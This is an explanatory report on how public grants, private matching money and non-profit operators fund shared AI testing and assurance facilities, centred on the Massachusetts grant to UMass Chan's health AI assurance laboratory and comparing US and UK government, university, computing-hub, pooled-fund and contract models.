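# Public and private funding of AI testing facilities: state grants, matching investment and non-profit operators

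## What a shared AI testing facility is and what has to be paid for

A shared AI testing facility is a set of staff, equipment, data, software and premises to which many organisations can bring AI systems for testing. Governments help pay for such facilities, often on condition that companies, universities or foundations also contribute money. A university or non-profit institute often runs the work. In April 2024, for example, UMass Chan, the public medical school in Worcester, Massachusetts, announced a Health AI Assurance Laboratory with a $555,000 state grant and $137,000 in private matching money.

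A company might have software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and predicts which pregnant women will develop heart complications. The software does well on the company's own records. The company packages it in a container, a bundle that runs the same way on any suitable computer, and brings it to a laboratory. Staff there run it on recordings from patients the company has never seen and check whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Then they observe how clinicians interpret the output in a mock clinic, with volunteers acting as patients. This example combines several pieces of work at the UMass Chan laboratory that Worcester Business Journal described in *Making sure AI works*. The laboratory's leaders built a database of millions of electrocardiograms to test a product of this kind.

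Testing on unfamiliar records matters because a model can score well on the data it learned from by picking up quirks of that data, such as those caused by one hospital's machines. Engineers call this overfitting. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) therefore recommends validating the model on data held back from training, ideally from other institutions and patient populations, and recording the cases where it fails. Few small companies can get records from several hospitals on their own, so access to such records is a large part of what a shared facility offers them.

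### Testing, assurance and sharing

Testing means running a system under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, describes one such test in an account of its own testing laboratory (MITRE, 2024). A company had built AI into a microscope to speed up cancer diagnosis. MITRE's team wrote software that degraded the images with defects familiar to pathology departments: poor focus, uneven lighting, coloured fringes from the lens and a dark halo at the edge. Under those conditions, the system had trouble identifying cells that might be cancerous.

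AI assurance is wider than testing. It means finding, measuring and managing an AI system's risks so that others have grounds to rely on it. MITRE's *AI Assurance* defines it as a process that runs through the system's whole life, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds communicating the findings. When MITRE assessed a hospital robot, the team listed 58 risks, ranked misidentifying the patient and getting lost highest, and then changed the design by adding more identity checks and better navigation software. A test could have measured how often the robot got lost, but assurance also included ranking that risk above 56 others and changing the design to address it.

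In US health care, a facility that assesses other organisations' products is usually called an assurance laboratory. The European Union has testing and experimentation facilities, which the European Commission describes as "open to all technology providers across Europe" in *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. Openness may become part of the legal definition in the EU. EARTO, the association of European research and technology organisations, has welcomed draft EU rules that require "transparent and non-discriminatory access" to such infrastructure.

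### The cost items

The first cost is test data. Someone has to extract hospital records, clean them, link them, get permission to use them and keep them current. UMass Chan's list of the laboratory's resources includes a research informatics core for this work. Test data also become less useful once developers learn what is in them, because developers can then tune the next version of their system to pass.

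Test software ranges from general platforms to tools that staff write for a single product, like the one that blurred the microscope's images. MITRE has a portable, web-based system for measuring how people and AI work together, which it can synchronise with two observation rooms. Computing may be a secure cloud service, as at UMass Chan, or a large cluster. MITRE's laboratory can use 248 Nvidia H100 processors, but that cluster is for training federal agencies' models. Running a finished diagnostic product needs far less computing power. Premises can be the biggest physical item. UMass Chan's simulation centre covers 24,000 square feet and can simulate clinics, hospital wards and care at home.

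Staff are harder to find than processors. Assurance work requires some mix of expertise in machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, and British providers told the UK government that they struggle to hire people with the full range. A health laboratory also needs clinicians. According to its *AI Assurance Lab Overview*, the UMass Chan team draws on two university campuses and MITRE.

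The last item, access to the system under test, rarely has a stated price, and budgets easily leave it out. Testers may need the model itself, its training data or documents on how the developer manages it. Developers withhold these for fear of exposing trade secrets or weakening their security, or because they have a product to ship. UMass Chan's *Eligibility Criteria* require a company to be willing to share its training data so that the laboratory can look for bias and replicate the system. Providing access still costs money for lawyers' hours, secure storage and the time of the developer's engineers.

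Funders distinguish capital costs (lasting assets) from running costs (recurring bills) because many grants favour one over the other. The eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), the US rules for federal grants, count land, buildings, equipment and intellectual property, including software, as capital assets if they stay useful for more than a year and the recipient's accounts treat them as assets. Each piece of equipment must also cost at least $10,000, or the recipient's own accounting threshold if that is lower. State programmes may draw the line differently, but the federal definition is a reasonable model. On that basis, the six items divide roughly as follows.

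| Item | Capital cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Building or buying a lasting dataset, where the accounts treat it as an asset | New records, cleaning, permissions, privacy reviews |
| Test software | Buying or developing a platform | Annual licences, maintenance, one-off tools for each product |
| Computing | Servers the facility owns | Cloud rental, electricity, technical support |
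| Secure premises | Construction, fitting out, observation equipment | Rent, insurance, guarding, repairs |
| Expert staff | Little or nothing, apart from time spent building an asset | Salaries, training, clinicians' hours |
| Access to the system under test | Perhaps an isolated machine or secure link | Legal agreements, secure handling, support from the developer |

Computing power is a capital cost if the facility buys it and a running cost if the facility rents it. Staff are always a running cost, so a programme that pays only for assets will fund rooms and servers but nobody to run the tests. Where the university already owns the building, a modest grant can cover much of what the facility still needs.

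### The parties and what they want

Public funders usually want more than safe products. When Yvonne Hao, then the Massachusetts secretary of economic development, presented the state's grant, she mentioned a stronger health AI industry and careers for students as well as responsible innovation. These aims are mostly compatible, but a laboratory that rejects many local products would serve patients well while working against the industrial policy, at least in the short run.

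Operators want income, research material and standing in their field, as well as to fulfil their stated mission. Terence Flotte, UMass Chan's provost, said that nobody had consistently required AI tools to be proven safe and effective, as drugs and devices must be, and that assurance laboratories should begin to fill that gap. Doug Robbins, a vice president at MITRE, looked forward to a national network of laboratories, starting with a link between the Worcester laboratory and MITRE's own.

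A private contributor may give out of philanthropy, but companies generally hope for better products, useful contacts or early knowledge of how testers think. The investment firm Red Cell Partners later began collaborating with UMass Chan. Timothy Ferris, who heads the firm's healthcare practice, told Healthcare Innovation that the partners were "refining and making the technology that clinicians and hospital systems want" (*UMass Chan, Red Cell Partners Collaborate on AI Assurance*).

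Developers want to find faults before their customers do, and they want something to show those customers. UMass Chan, in *For Companies*, offers developers "a neutral space for independent validation" and access to its datasets and simulation rooms. Developers also want testing to be quick and cheap, and bad results to stay private. Sometimes the developer is also the private contributor, in which case it helps fund the facility that tests its product.

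The hospitals that buy the product, the clinicians who use it and the patients they use it on need the unflattering findings most and have the least say in the arrangement. They also have reason to ask who did the testing. The UK government reports that the organisation giving the assurance matters as much to the public as the process. In Worcester Business Journal's *UMass Chan to open AI assurance lab*, Brian Anderson compared the Worcester laboratory to Consumer Reports, the American non-profit that rates household goods. Anderson leads the Coalition for Health AI, which helped to set the laboratory's guidelines. His comparison only partly fits, because Consumer Reports writes for buyers, while Anderson also described working with developers to repair biased models, which is closer to consulting.

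### Grants, contracts and matching money

A contract suits a state health department that wants to know whether a triage tool it plans to buy works, because the department is buying the answer for its own use. If the state instead wants to support a laboratory that any company can use, a grant is a better fit, because the work is for the public's benefit. US federal law makes the same distinction. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit. It uses a grant when it is passing on something of value for a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be involved, it uses a cooperative agreement. The statute binds only federal agencies, but the distinction is useful to states too.

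The choice between a grant and a contract affects what the funder can demand later. According to the US Department of Energy's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, the government describes the work under a contract, may restrict publication and can treat failure to deliver as default. Under a grant, the applicant defines the work, the funder encourages publication and the recipient owes its best efforts, so a disappointing outcome may not be a breach.

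A matching requirement is a grant condition that other parties contribute a set proportion of the grant. The match rate is their contribution divided by the grant. If others must add $25 for every $100 of grant, the match rate is 25%, and their contribution makes up 20% of the total. The Massachusetts figures are almost exactly in this proportion. The contribution may be cash or in kind, meaning staff time, equipment, data or space at an agreed money value. It can also come from public sources. Each EU facility has a budget of €40–60 million, half of it from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*. The other half, an apparent match rate of 100%, can include national, regional or even other EU funds.

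Public money often reaches the operator through a quasi-public agency, which a state creates for public purposes but runs outside its ordinary departments. The Worcester grant came from one called the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative (MassTech). The state legislature founded MassTech in 1982 to promote the technology sector, according to MassTech's *History*. Its statute, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Massachusetts Technology Park Corporation; creation; board of directors; employees*, places it in the state's economic development office but largely frees it from that office's control. The secretary of economic development or a designee still chairs the board, and the other 22 seats include six for academics and six for heads or chief engineers of technology businesses. MassTech may deal with an organisation in which a director has an interest if the director discloses it and takes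 no part in the decision. Quasi-public agencies can be hard for outsiders to follow. MuckRock reported in *In Massachusetts, quasi-government entities face blurred lines in transparency and oversight* that they must generally answer public-records requests, but that some do not have to send financial summaries to any state body.

A non-profit technology institute, such as MITRE, does technical work under grants and contracts. It has no shareholders who would profit from pleasing a customer, but it still has a motive to do so because it has salaries to pay and needs the next contract.

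### How money, data and results move

The public funder pays the operator, sometimes through a quasi-public agency. The private contributor provides its match to the operator in cash or in kind. Developers may also pay the operator testing fees. The operator uses these contributions and fees to cover the items in the table above.

Hospitals supply the operator with patient records, which should stay inside the operator's secure environment. The developer supplies its product and perhaps its training data. Running the product there, as in the electrocardiogram example, means the developer never has to hold the patient records.

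The operator reports test results to the developer, and often to no one else. MITRE gave the microscope's maker a report on the risks and possible remedies, and suggested more work before any clinical use. Its public summary does not name the company. Hospitals and patients see results only if the grant or the operator's rules require disclosure, or if the developer chooses to share them. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, a proposal for a public-private partnership in this field, called for performance reports that the laboratories could share widely.

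### One sector's products or the most capable general models

The facilities described so far test products for one sector, where the task is narrow and experts can usually say what a right answer looks like. Testing the most capable general models, which can write software, hold a conversation or look for security holes, costs much more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does this work alongside wider research, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its annual budget is more than a hundred times the grant and match in Worcester combined.

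Computing accounts for part of the difference. Testing a diagnostic product takes one pass over each patient's record. A general model may fail at a hacking task on a small computing budget and succeed on a larger one, so a low-budget test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The institute has warned of this, adding that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

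Facilities also differ in how much secrecy they need. A health laboratory mainly protects patients' records and a company's code. The AI Security Institute gets access to leading models before their release, when a leak could do far more damage, and some of its findings could help an attacker. It employs a security engineering team to build the platforms its researchers work on. A European-style open-door facility would be hard to run under these conditions, and a funder who models a hospital-software laboratory's budget or secrecy on the institute's will overspend.

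## Deciding whether to use public money, and in what form

Developers gain from testing their own products, so a government needs a reason to pay for testing. The usual reasons are that many people can reuse a good test, no single developer gains enough to build one, and buyers cannot check sellers' claims themselves. These reasons support covering only some of a testing facility's costs.

### The case for public money

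A test method costs money to develop but almost nothing to reuse. If one hospital finds a way to check whether heart software does worse on recordings from older machines, any number of other hospitals can follow the same steps without taking anything from the first. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published a reusable test of chemistry knowledge in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions that experts chose and reviewed, which Scale has put to roughly 30 leading models and could put to more without writing new ones.

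Developers acting alone invest too little in shared testing resources. Suppose ten companies sell software that reads electrocardiograms. A well-made test dataset would cost $500,000 and save each company $100,000 in mistakes and lost sales. The dataset is worth $1 million to the ten together, twice its cost, but a company that built it alone would lose $400,000. The companies could split the cost, but each would do best by letting the other nine pay. A grant avoids this problem. But if one of the ten expects to save $600,000, that company would build the dataset anyway, and a grant would add nothing unless it required the company to share. Funders use the term "additionality" to mean the part of a result that would not have happened without public money.

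Test data are harder to share than methods because they lose their value once developers have seen them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the key was ensuring no model had ever been exposed to the test. Somebody therefore has to keep the data private and use them to test other people's products. This is probably the best argument for funding a facility rather than paying someone to publish a dataset.

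Testing can also inform buyers. A hospital cannot tell from a sales presentation how often a product fails, and the seller can choose which figures to present. If buyers cannot tell careful products from careless ones, a developer cannot charge more or sell more by testing. Published results from an outside tester solve this. The US government already provides them for cars. Its road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A laboratory that reports only to the developer may improve the product, but it does not inform buyers, so a funder who relies on this argument has to insist on publication.

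### What the NIH pilots found

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, found some evidence that researchers lack shared tests. It tried out AI assurance on real projects of its own to identify obstacles. NIH (2026) reported that its researchers lacked practical playbooks, formal benchmarks, testing methods and standard tools. They often built their own tools instead, and spent time on resources that were costly, duplicated or badly suited to the job. NIH recommended a shared laboratory, the Collaborative Research for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence Lab (CORAL), to produce the missing material.

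This fits the argument about reuse. If twenty research groups each write a tool for the same job, nineteen of them have wasted their time. But NIH's summary doesn't estimate the hours or dollars lost, so it cannot show that a laboratory would save more than it cost. A small team could write playbooks and post standard tools online without a laboratory. The pilots also concerned people who develop and use AI in research, so they provide little evidence about whether companies would pay for testing or whether hospitals would act on the results.

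MITRE ran the work with NIH and joined in the recommendation. The published record, *NIH AI Assurance Lab Pilot* (2026), also lists contributors from five universities and hospitals and from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so the findings draw on a wider group. But MITRE operates the federal government's research centre for health and already has an AI testing laboratory, so it would be an obvious candidate to run the new one. The diagnosis may well be right, but before spending much because of it, a funder should get a second opinion, ideally from researchers who would gain nothing from a new laboratory.

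### Objections to paying

A subsidised testing facility could take customers from existing commercial testers. It could also hire away their staff, who are already scarce, and so add less testing overall than its budget would otherwise pay for.

The Scale project shows how much a company can do without a public facility. Scale knew how to write tests and asked the government which area of national security to start with. The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks. On Fenkell's account, the company lacked direction and expertise about threats, neither of which requires a public building. Fenkell has an interest in that conclusion, and told FedScoop that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. The case against a public facility is strong wherever a firm already sells the test at a reasonable price. It is weaker for tests that no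 customer wants to commission, such as one that would help hospitals but embarrass their suppliers.

Others object that developers should pay for their own testing, as drug companies pay for their own trials. This is right for individual tests. When a laboratory spends a week testing one company's product, that company gets most of the benefit and can pay a fee. A fee works less well for the dataset behind the test, because the first customer would have to pay for something that all later customers use. A levy on every developer could pay for the dataset without taxpayers' money, but it would need legislation and a definition of who counts as a developer, which is hard to write when hospitals build some of their own tools.

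A funder also should not assume that buyers want testing facilities. The Coalition for Health AI promoted a network of assurance laboratories for more than a year, then dropped it after conversations with health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Federal health officials also refused to fund such laboratories.

A subsidy may also entrench one way of testing. Scale's chemistry test covers questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. In part of the test, models' ratings of how dangerous the questions were differed significantly from experts' ratings, and models usually answered even when they recognised a possible danger. Scale regards this as a fault in the models, and is probably right. But if a government adopted the test, one group of experts' judgement would become the official view of which chemistry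 is dangerous, and developers would train their models to match it.

NIH's researchers, by contrast, had too few standards to follow. A funder can reduce the risk of entrenchment by paying for shared data, letting several groups propose ways to use it, and giving every grant an end date. I don't think this risk is a reason to fund nothing, because a dominant commercial test can become entrenched in the same way.

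### Testing inside government

The government supports testing most directly when it employs the testers itself. The main US example is a small centre within NIST, the federal institute for measurement and standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

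The centre's budget is modest. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives NIST's own figure as $11.0 million and sets out a request to raise the budget to $28.0 million in 2027. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

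The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, about eight times as much. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for it, or about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury described this as an investment, not a yearly budget, so adding it to the £66 million would not give the institute's annual spending.

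Testing in-house gives the government the most control over what testers examine and how they handle secrets. It also exposes the testers to politics. The US centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST took over as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in informally supervising the staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

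Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Either way, a centre that does not publish its findings cannot inform buyers, and so loses one of the main justifications for its public funding.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the same basic form, as a directorate of a government department, but it publishes its research. One of its recent studies found that leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The difference between the two countries suggests that in-house testing can be open or closed depending on who is in charge, so a legislature that wants openness should write it into law.

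A government can start quickly if it builds on a team it already has. In July 2026 an existing NIST division launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they never see. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reported that testing would begin that summer with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST planned to accept very few outside tests and models at first, while it worked out how to collaborate with their suppliers. Starting small lets a funder find problems before paying for a large programme.

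A legislature can end an in-house programme in any year by cutting its budget, but the government then loses the people it trained. Congress may make the US centre more permanent. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate House draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Several AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would expand government evaluation, but none is law.

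### Funding a university centre

In September 2024 NIST awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a joint centre on testing modern AI. The centre develops measures, tools and evaluation procedures, so it invents tests more than it checks products. The university planned to try these methods in fields such as education, finance, transport and energy.

NIST calls the award a grant and made it through a research grant programme. But the name "cooperative research center" and the centre's work supporting NIST's own AI laboratory suggest a cooperative agreement, with NIST closely involved, so the legal form is not entirely clear. Anyone copying the arrangement should decide how much say the funder will have and put that in the award, whatever the centre is called.

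The university runs the day-to-day work within aims agreed with NIST. Under the usual federal grant rules, it can keep the copyright in what it produces, and the government gets a free licence to use the material for federal purposes. These terms suit test methods, which gain value as more people use them, but they are riskier for private test data, so the award should specify who may see the data.

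A university can start fairly quickly if it already has the right researchers. Carnegie Mellon had a centre on language models, another that helps the US military judge whether AI systems are trustworthy, and a team that studies AI security flaws. A university without such groups would have to recruit them, so $6 million would pay for less work. The funder can end its support by not renewing the award, and the university can carry on if it finds other money. NIST has also funded MITRE, so non-profit institutes can receive this kind of support too.

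### Sharing computing power

If testers have good methods but too few processors, a government can help them share machines. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic science, opened a $100 million programme of this kind in the summer of 2026. It expects to give about ten state or regional hubs $4 million to $12 million each over five years.

Under the rules in *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), NSF pays for technical staff, coordination and training, but universities and their partners must find the money for computing, data and software themselves. This avoids the common mistake of funding equipment that nobody is paid to run, but a hub could end up with staff and too few machines. Applicants therefore have to show that they have or are acquiring the computing resources, and that these will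 last for the full five years.

At those rates, each hub gets between $800,000 and $2.4 million a year from NSF. NSF says that Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support participants. But the programme sets no match rate and forbids applicants from promising a contribution in their formal budgets. The plan depends on the partners' money, which is not part of the federal award.

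The hubs are for scientific research in general, so a laboratory that tests AI would have to compete for time with chemists and astronomers. Each consortium decides how to divide the computing time. The laboratory would also need to check that a shared machine was secure enough for patient records or a company's unreleased model. This form of funding is slow to start because partners have to agree on how to run the hub and raise money before they apply. The first deadline was 4 November 2026. When the NSF award ends, the consortium keeps the machines but has to pay for electricity and repairs.

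NSF is also building a more central alternative, a new centre to widen researchers' access to computing (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). Many product tests need neither this centre nor the less central option.

### Pooling government and company money

A government can also set up a fund with companies and foundations. The UK's AI Security Institute leads one called the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as people intend. It started in July 2025 with about £15 million, and its backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund does not run a testing facility, but a testing programme could use the same structure.

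Pooling spreads the cost and brings in resources that governments find hard to buy, such as access to the newest models. It also makes the headline total hard to interpret. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, nominally a match of up to 200%. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies' share consists of credits and model access rather than cash, so it cannot pay for biologists' salaries or rent. If the laboratory uses only half of the credits, the contribution is worth at most £100 million, and the companies may spend much less than that to provide it.

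Control of the fund depends on the founding agreement, which should specify who picks the projects and whether a contributor can block one. It should also settle who owns the results, because companies may expect to see them early. Negotiating these terms can take a long time, although a company can hand out credits quickly once everyone has signed. Any contributor may later leave, which would be expensive for a laboratory that has built its software around that company's models. The arrangement is most awkward when the fund exists to test a contributor's own products.

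### Buying tests by contract

A government that needs an answer only for itself can buy the test, as a state health department might before choosing a triage tool. The department sets the question and the deadline. The contract should also give it the test data and the right to publish, or it may have to buy the same test again.

Scale's chemistry test came from a cooperative research and development agreement with the US centre, under which a federal agency may contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay the company. The government got a test without buying it, while Scale gained publicity and a closer relationship with a possible customer. The first test appeared 20 months after the partners announced the agreement in February 2025. A contract with a deadline might have been quicker, but the government would have had to pay and to know in advance exactly what it wanted.

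The choice between buying tests and funding a facility depends largely on how many tests the government needs. A facility has a fixed yearly cost, F, which is mostly salaries, and an extra cost, c, for each test, while a contractor charges a price, p, per test. The facility is cheaper when the number of tests in a year is greater than F ÷ (p − c). In a hypothetical case where the fixed cost is $600,000, each test costs an extra $20,000 and a contractor charges $60,000, the break-even point is 15 tests a year. A department that buys four AI tools a year is unlikely to need its own laboratory. Fewer tests are enough to justify a facility whose methods are useful to many other people.

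### Choosing a form

The table compares the forms. The entries on speed are rough, because so much depends on what already exists.

| Form and example | Who controls the work | Who holds the results | How fast it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body: CAISSI, $11.0 million a year | Officials and their political superiors | The government, which decides what to publish | Within weeks in an existing team, much slower from nothing | A budget cut, with the loss of trained staff |
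| University centre: Carnegie Mellon, $6 million | The university, within agreed aims | Usually the university, with a licence for the government | Months, if the experts are already there | The award runs out |
| Shared computing: NSF hubs, $4–12 million each | The consortium | Normally the researchers who use the machines | Slowly, since partners must first raise money | The award runs out, but the machines and bills remain |
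| Pooled fund: AI Biosecurity Lab, £100 million plus up to £200 million in credits | Whoever the founding agreement names | Whoever the founding agreement names | Slowly, because of the negotiations | Contributors leave or the money runs out |
| Contract: a state buying a test of a triage tool | The government, through its specification | Whoever the contract names | Quickly, if suppliers exist | The supplier delivers the report |

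A funder can work through the decision in this order:

1. Name the decision that the test results should inform, and the people who will make it. If nobody can, stop there.
2. Ask commercial testers what they would charge. If the government is the only user and the price is reasonable, buy the test by contract.
3. If many others would use the results, separate the shared costs from the costs of testing each product. Consider public money for the methods and data, and charge developers for the rest.
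4. Ask what would happen without the grant. If a company would build the same thing and share it anyway, keep the money.
5. Find out what is actually missing. Fund a university if it is methods, and shared computing if it is processors. A state capital grant, like the one in Worcester, suits a laboratory that has staff but lacks equipment. If the work needs official secrets or models that companies have not released, test in-house.
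6. Bring in company money only after deciding what the companies may influence.
7. Before paying anything, agree on what the tester must publish, who keeps the data and when the support ends. Start with a few tests, and expand only if someone uses the results.

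## A grant followed through: the Massachusetts health AI laboratory

The Worcester laboratory's $555,000 came from a programme meant to help Massachusetts technology companies grow. The programme's rules, set out in MassTech's *Grant Solicitation for Technology & Innovation Ecosystem Awards Program* (2022), cover projects in fields from blockchain to marine technology. They determined what the laboratory could buy, when it would get the money and what it had to report, but included almost nothing about how it should test AI.

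### Who could apply and who decided

The programme pays for facilities and other resources that many companies in a sector need but none could build alone. MassTech listed ten priority sectors, including artificial intelligence and digital health, and welcomed projects that combined them. It gave test and evaluation facilities as an example of a suitable project, so a health AI laboratory clearly suited the programme.

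The lead applicant had to be a non-profit or another economic development organisation working in Massachusetts, though a company could join as a partner. The state law behind the money, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Scientific and Technology Research and Development Matching Grant Fund*, is broader and allows grants to public bodies, universities and private businesses, as long as a private recipient's project brings a significant public benefit. The law clearly covers UMass Chan as a public institution, and MassTech accepted it as the lead.

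Applicants first sent a concept paper of no more than three pages describing the unmet need, the plan, the cost, the size of the grant they wanted and the source of the matching money. MassTech staff commented on the paper and could then invite a full application, with up to 28 pages of narrative and a budget for the whole project, including the parts the state would not fund. This order is sensible because it spares weak applicants the work of a full application and lets the funder find out early whether anyone is likely to provide the match.

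An external review committee then made recommendations to MassTech's board, which decided on awards but let the chief executive approve some smaller ones. MassTech took applications at any time and judged each one separately, so UMass Chan did not have to compete with a rival bid to run the same laboratory.

### Money for assets, paid afterwards

The state funds these grants by issuing bonds. Governments usually borrow for things that last, so that the taxpayers who repay the debt also benefit from what it bought. MassTech therefore pays only for spending that the recipient records as capital under standard US accounting rules. Equipment, technology platforms, land, buildings and renovation all qualify.

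Salaries for operating staff do not qualify for grant funding, with a narrow exception for people who manage the capital project itself, where the accounting rules allow it. A manager who oversees the construction of a secure data platform might qualify, but an analyst who later uses the platform to test products would not. Applicants had to show that they could pay their operating costs from other sources.

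MassTech also pays in arrears. If the laboratory needs servers, for example, the medical school buys them with its own money and sends MassTech an invoice, with evidence of the purchase and a certificate that it is a capital expense. The school must also have a signed agreement with each organisation providing matching funds, and must already have received the part of the match that is due. MassTech then repays the school if the state has released enough bond money.

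This protects the public, because the state pays nothing until the recipient can show what it has done, but it is harder on the recipient. A medical school can wait a few months for $100,000, but a small non-profit might have to borrow and bear the risk that the bond money arrives late.

The match had to equal at least 25% of the grant. It could come from the federal government, universities, non-profits, foundations or companies, in cash or in kind. Each contribution had to be necessary to the project, appear in the approved budget and be verifiable from the recipient's records, and it could not also count towards another state or federal project. Applicants could propose a different arrangement if they justified it. MassTech set the 25% minimum itself, since the law requires a dollar-for-dollar match for research grants from the same fund but exempts grants of this kind.

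MassTech did not require the match to be capital. A company could apparently lend the laboratory an engineer and count the engineer's time toward the match. The state's own money could not pay for that time, so this may be the most useful feature of the match for a testing laboratory, although $137,000 would not pay for many engineers.

### What the seven categories left out

MassTech assessed applications in seven categories.

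| Category | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|
| Viability | The project is feasible, meets a real need and will have users |
| Impact on a priority sector | It will help a sector or a cluster of companies grow |
| Direct economic impacts | It will bring jobs, business expansion or new companies within two to four years |
| Industry support and collaboration | Companies are helping to plan the project and carry it out |
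| Sustainability | It can support itself after the grant ends |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | It will make the state's technology sector more inclusive, including through the project team |
| Regional impact | It will benefit places beyond greater Boston and other established centres |

None of these categories covers the quality or independence of testing. Applicants did not have to explain how they would choose test data, who would check their methods or whether a company could influence a result. The inclusion category is about who works in the technology sector, so software that failed more often for Black patients would not have counted against an applicant under it. The industry category favours close ties with companies, some of which may make the products that need testing.

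MassTech was free to ask about testing, because it had said it would assess each application's technical merit and had reserved the right to consider other relevant factors. The external reviewers may have questioned UMass Chan closely about its methods, but their comments do not appear to be public. It would be unreasonable to expect a programme for ten sectors to contain detailed standards for one kind of laboratory, so a funder who pays for a testing facility out of a general economic programme should write those standards into the grant agreement rather than rely on the selection process.

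### The vote

The executive committee of MassTech's board, which can act for the full board, considered the laboratory on 26 October 2023. It was the sixth of seven items in a 49-minute meeting, according to the minutes, *Two Hundred and Eighty Fourth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2023). Sharron Wall, of MassTech's staff, told the committee that the project would create the country's first data-sharing capability for health AI assurance and give Massachusetts companies a competitive advantage. The money would pay for physical space and computer equipment.

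Members discussed the privacy of health data and then, with one abstention, approved a grant of up to $555,000. The minutes do not mention how the laboratory would test products or who would see the results. Someone may have raised these points, since the minutes are only a summary, but Wall's recorded case was about data and competitiveness, which the seven categories would lead an applicant to emphasise.

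At the same meeting the committee approved another award from the programme, $800,000 for a bio-incubator in Mansfield that provides space and equipment to young biotechnology companies. The following March the board approved $400,022 for Lever, a non-profit that runs an online platform for startups, as recorded in MassTech's *One Hundred and Thirty First Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2024). By April 2024 the programme had invested more than $12 million in seven projects, an average of about $1.7 million each. The laboratory's grant was about a third of that average.

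The $555,000 grant was probably also too large for the chief executive to approve alone. MassTech's *Two Hundred and Eighty Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2024) puts the limit for competitive grants at $500,000, counted over a fiscal year, though it dates from six months after the vote on the laboratory. The smaller Lever grant also went to the board, so size may not have been the only reason for a vote.

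### The arithmetic of the match

MassTech announced the award on 10 April 2024, together with $137,000 in matching investments from the private sector. The match rate is therefore:

$137,000 ÷ $555,000 = 24.7%

The two sums add up to $692,000, and the private share of that total is smaller:

$137,000 ÷ $692,000 = 19.8%

A match of 24.7% is slightly below the required 25%, which would have been $138,750. The difference is probably due to rounding, since UMass Chan's announcement gives the grant as both $555,000 and $550,000, and the match is almost exactly 25% of the lower figure.

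| Grant as stated | 25% of the grant | Stated match | Difference | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $555,000 | $138,750 | $137,000 | $1,750 short | 24.7% |
| $550,000 | $137,500 | $137,000 | $500 short | 24.9% |

The committee had approved a maximum, so the final grant may have been slightly lower. If it was $548,000, for example, the $137,000 match would be exactly 25%, and a press officer could have rounded the grant to $550,000. This is a guess, and MassTech may instead have accepted a slightly smaller match. Either way, the match appears to be at the minimum.

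The private contributors thus seem to have given only the 25% that the rules required. This is weak evidence of how much they valued the laboratory, because a company could have given the minimum whether it badly wanted the laboratory or was doing the state a favour. MassTech did not name the contributors in its announcement or say how much of the match was cash.

The $692,000 figure understates the laboratory's cost because it leaves out most of what the laboratory relies on, including the medical school's simulation centre, cloud platform and professors' time. A new laboratory without those resources would need a much larger budget.

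### From the vote to the first tests

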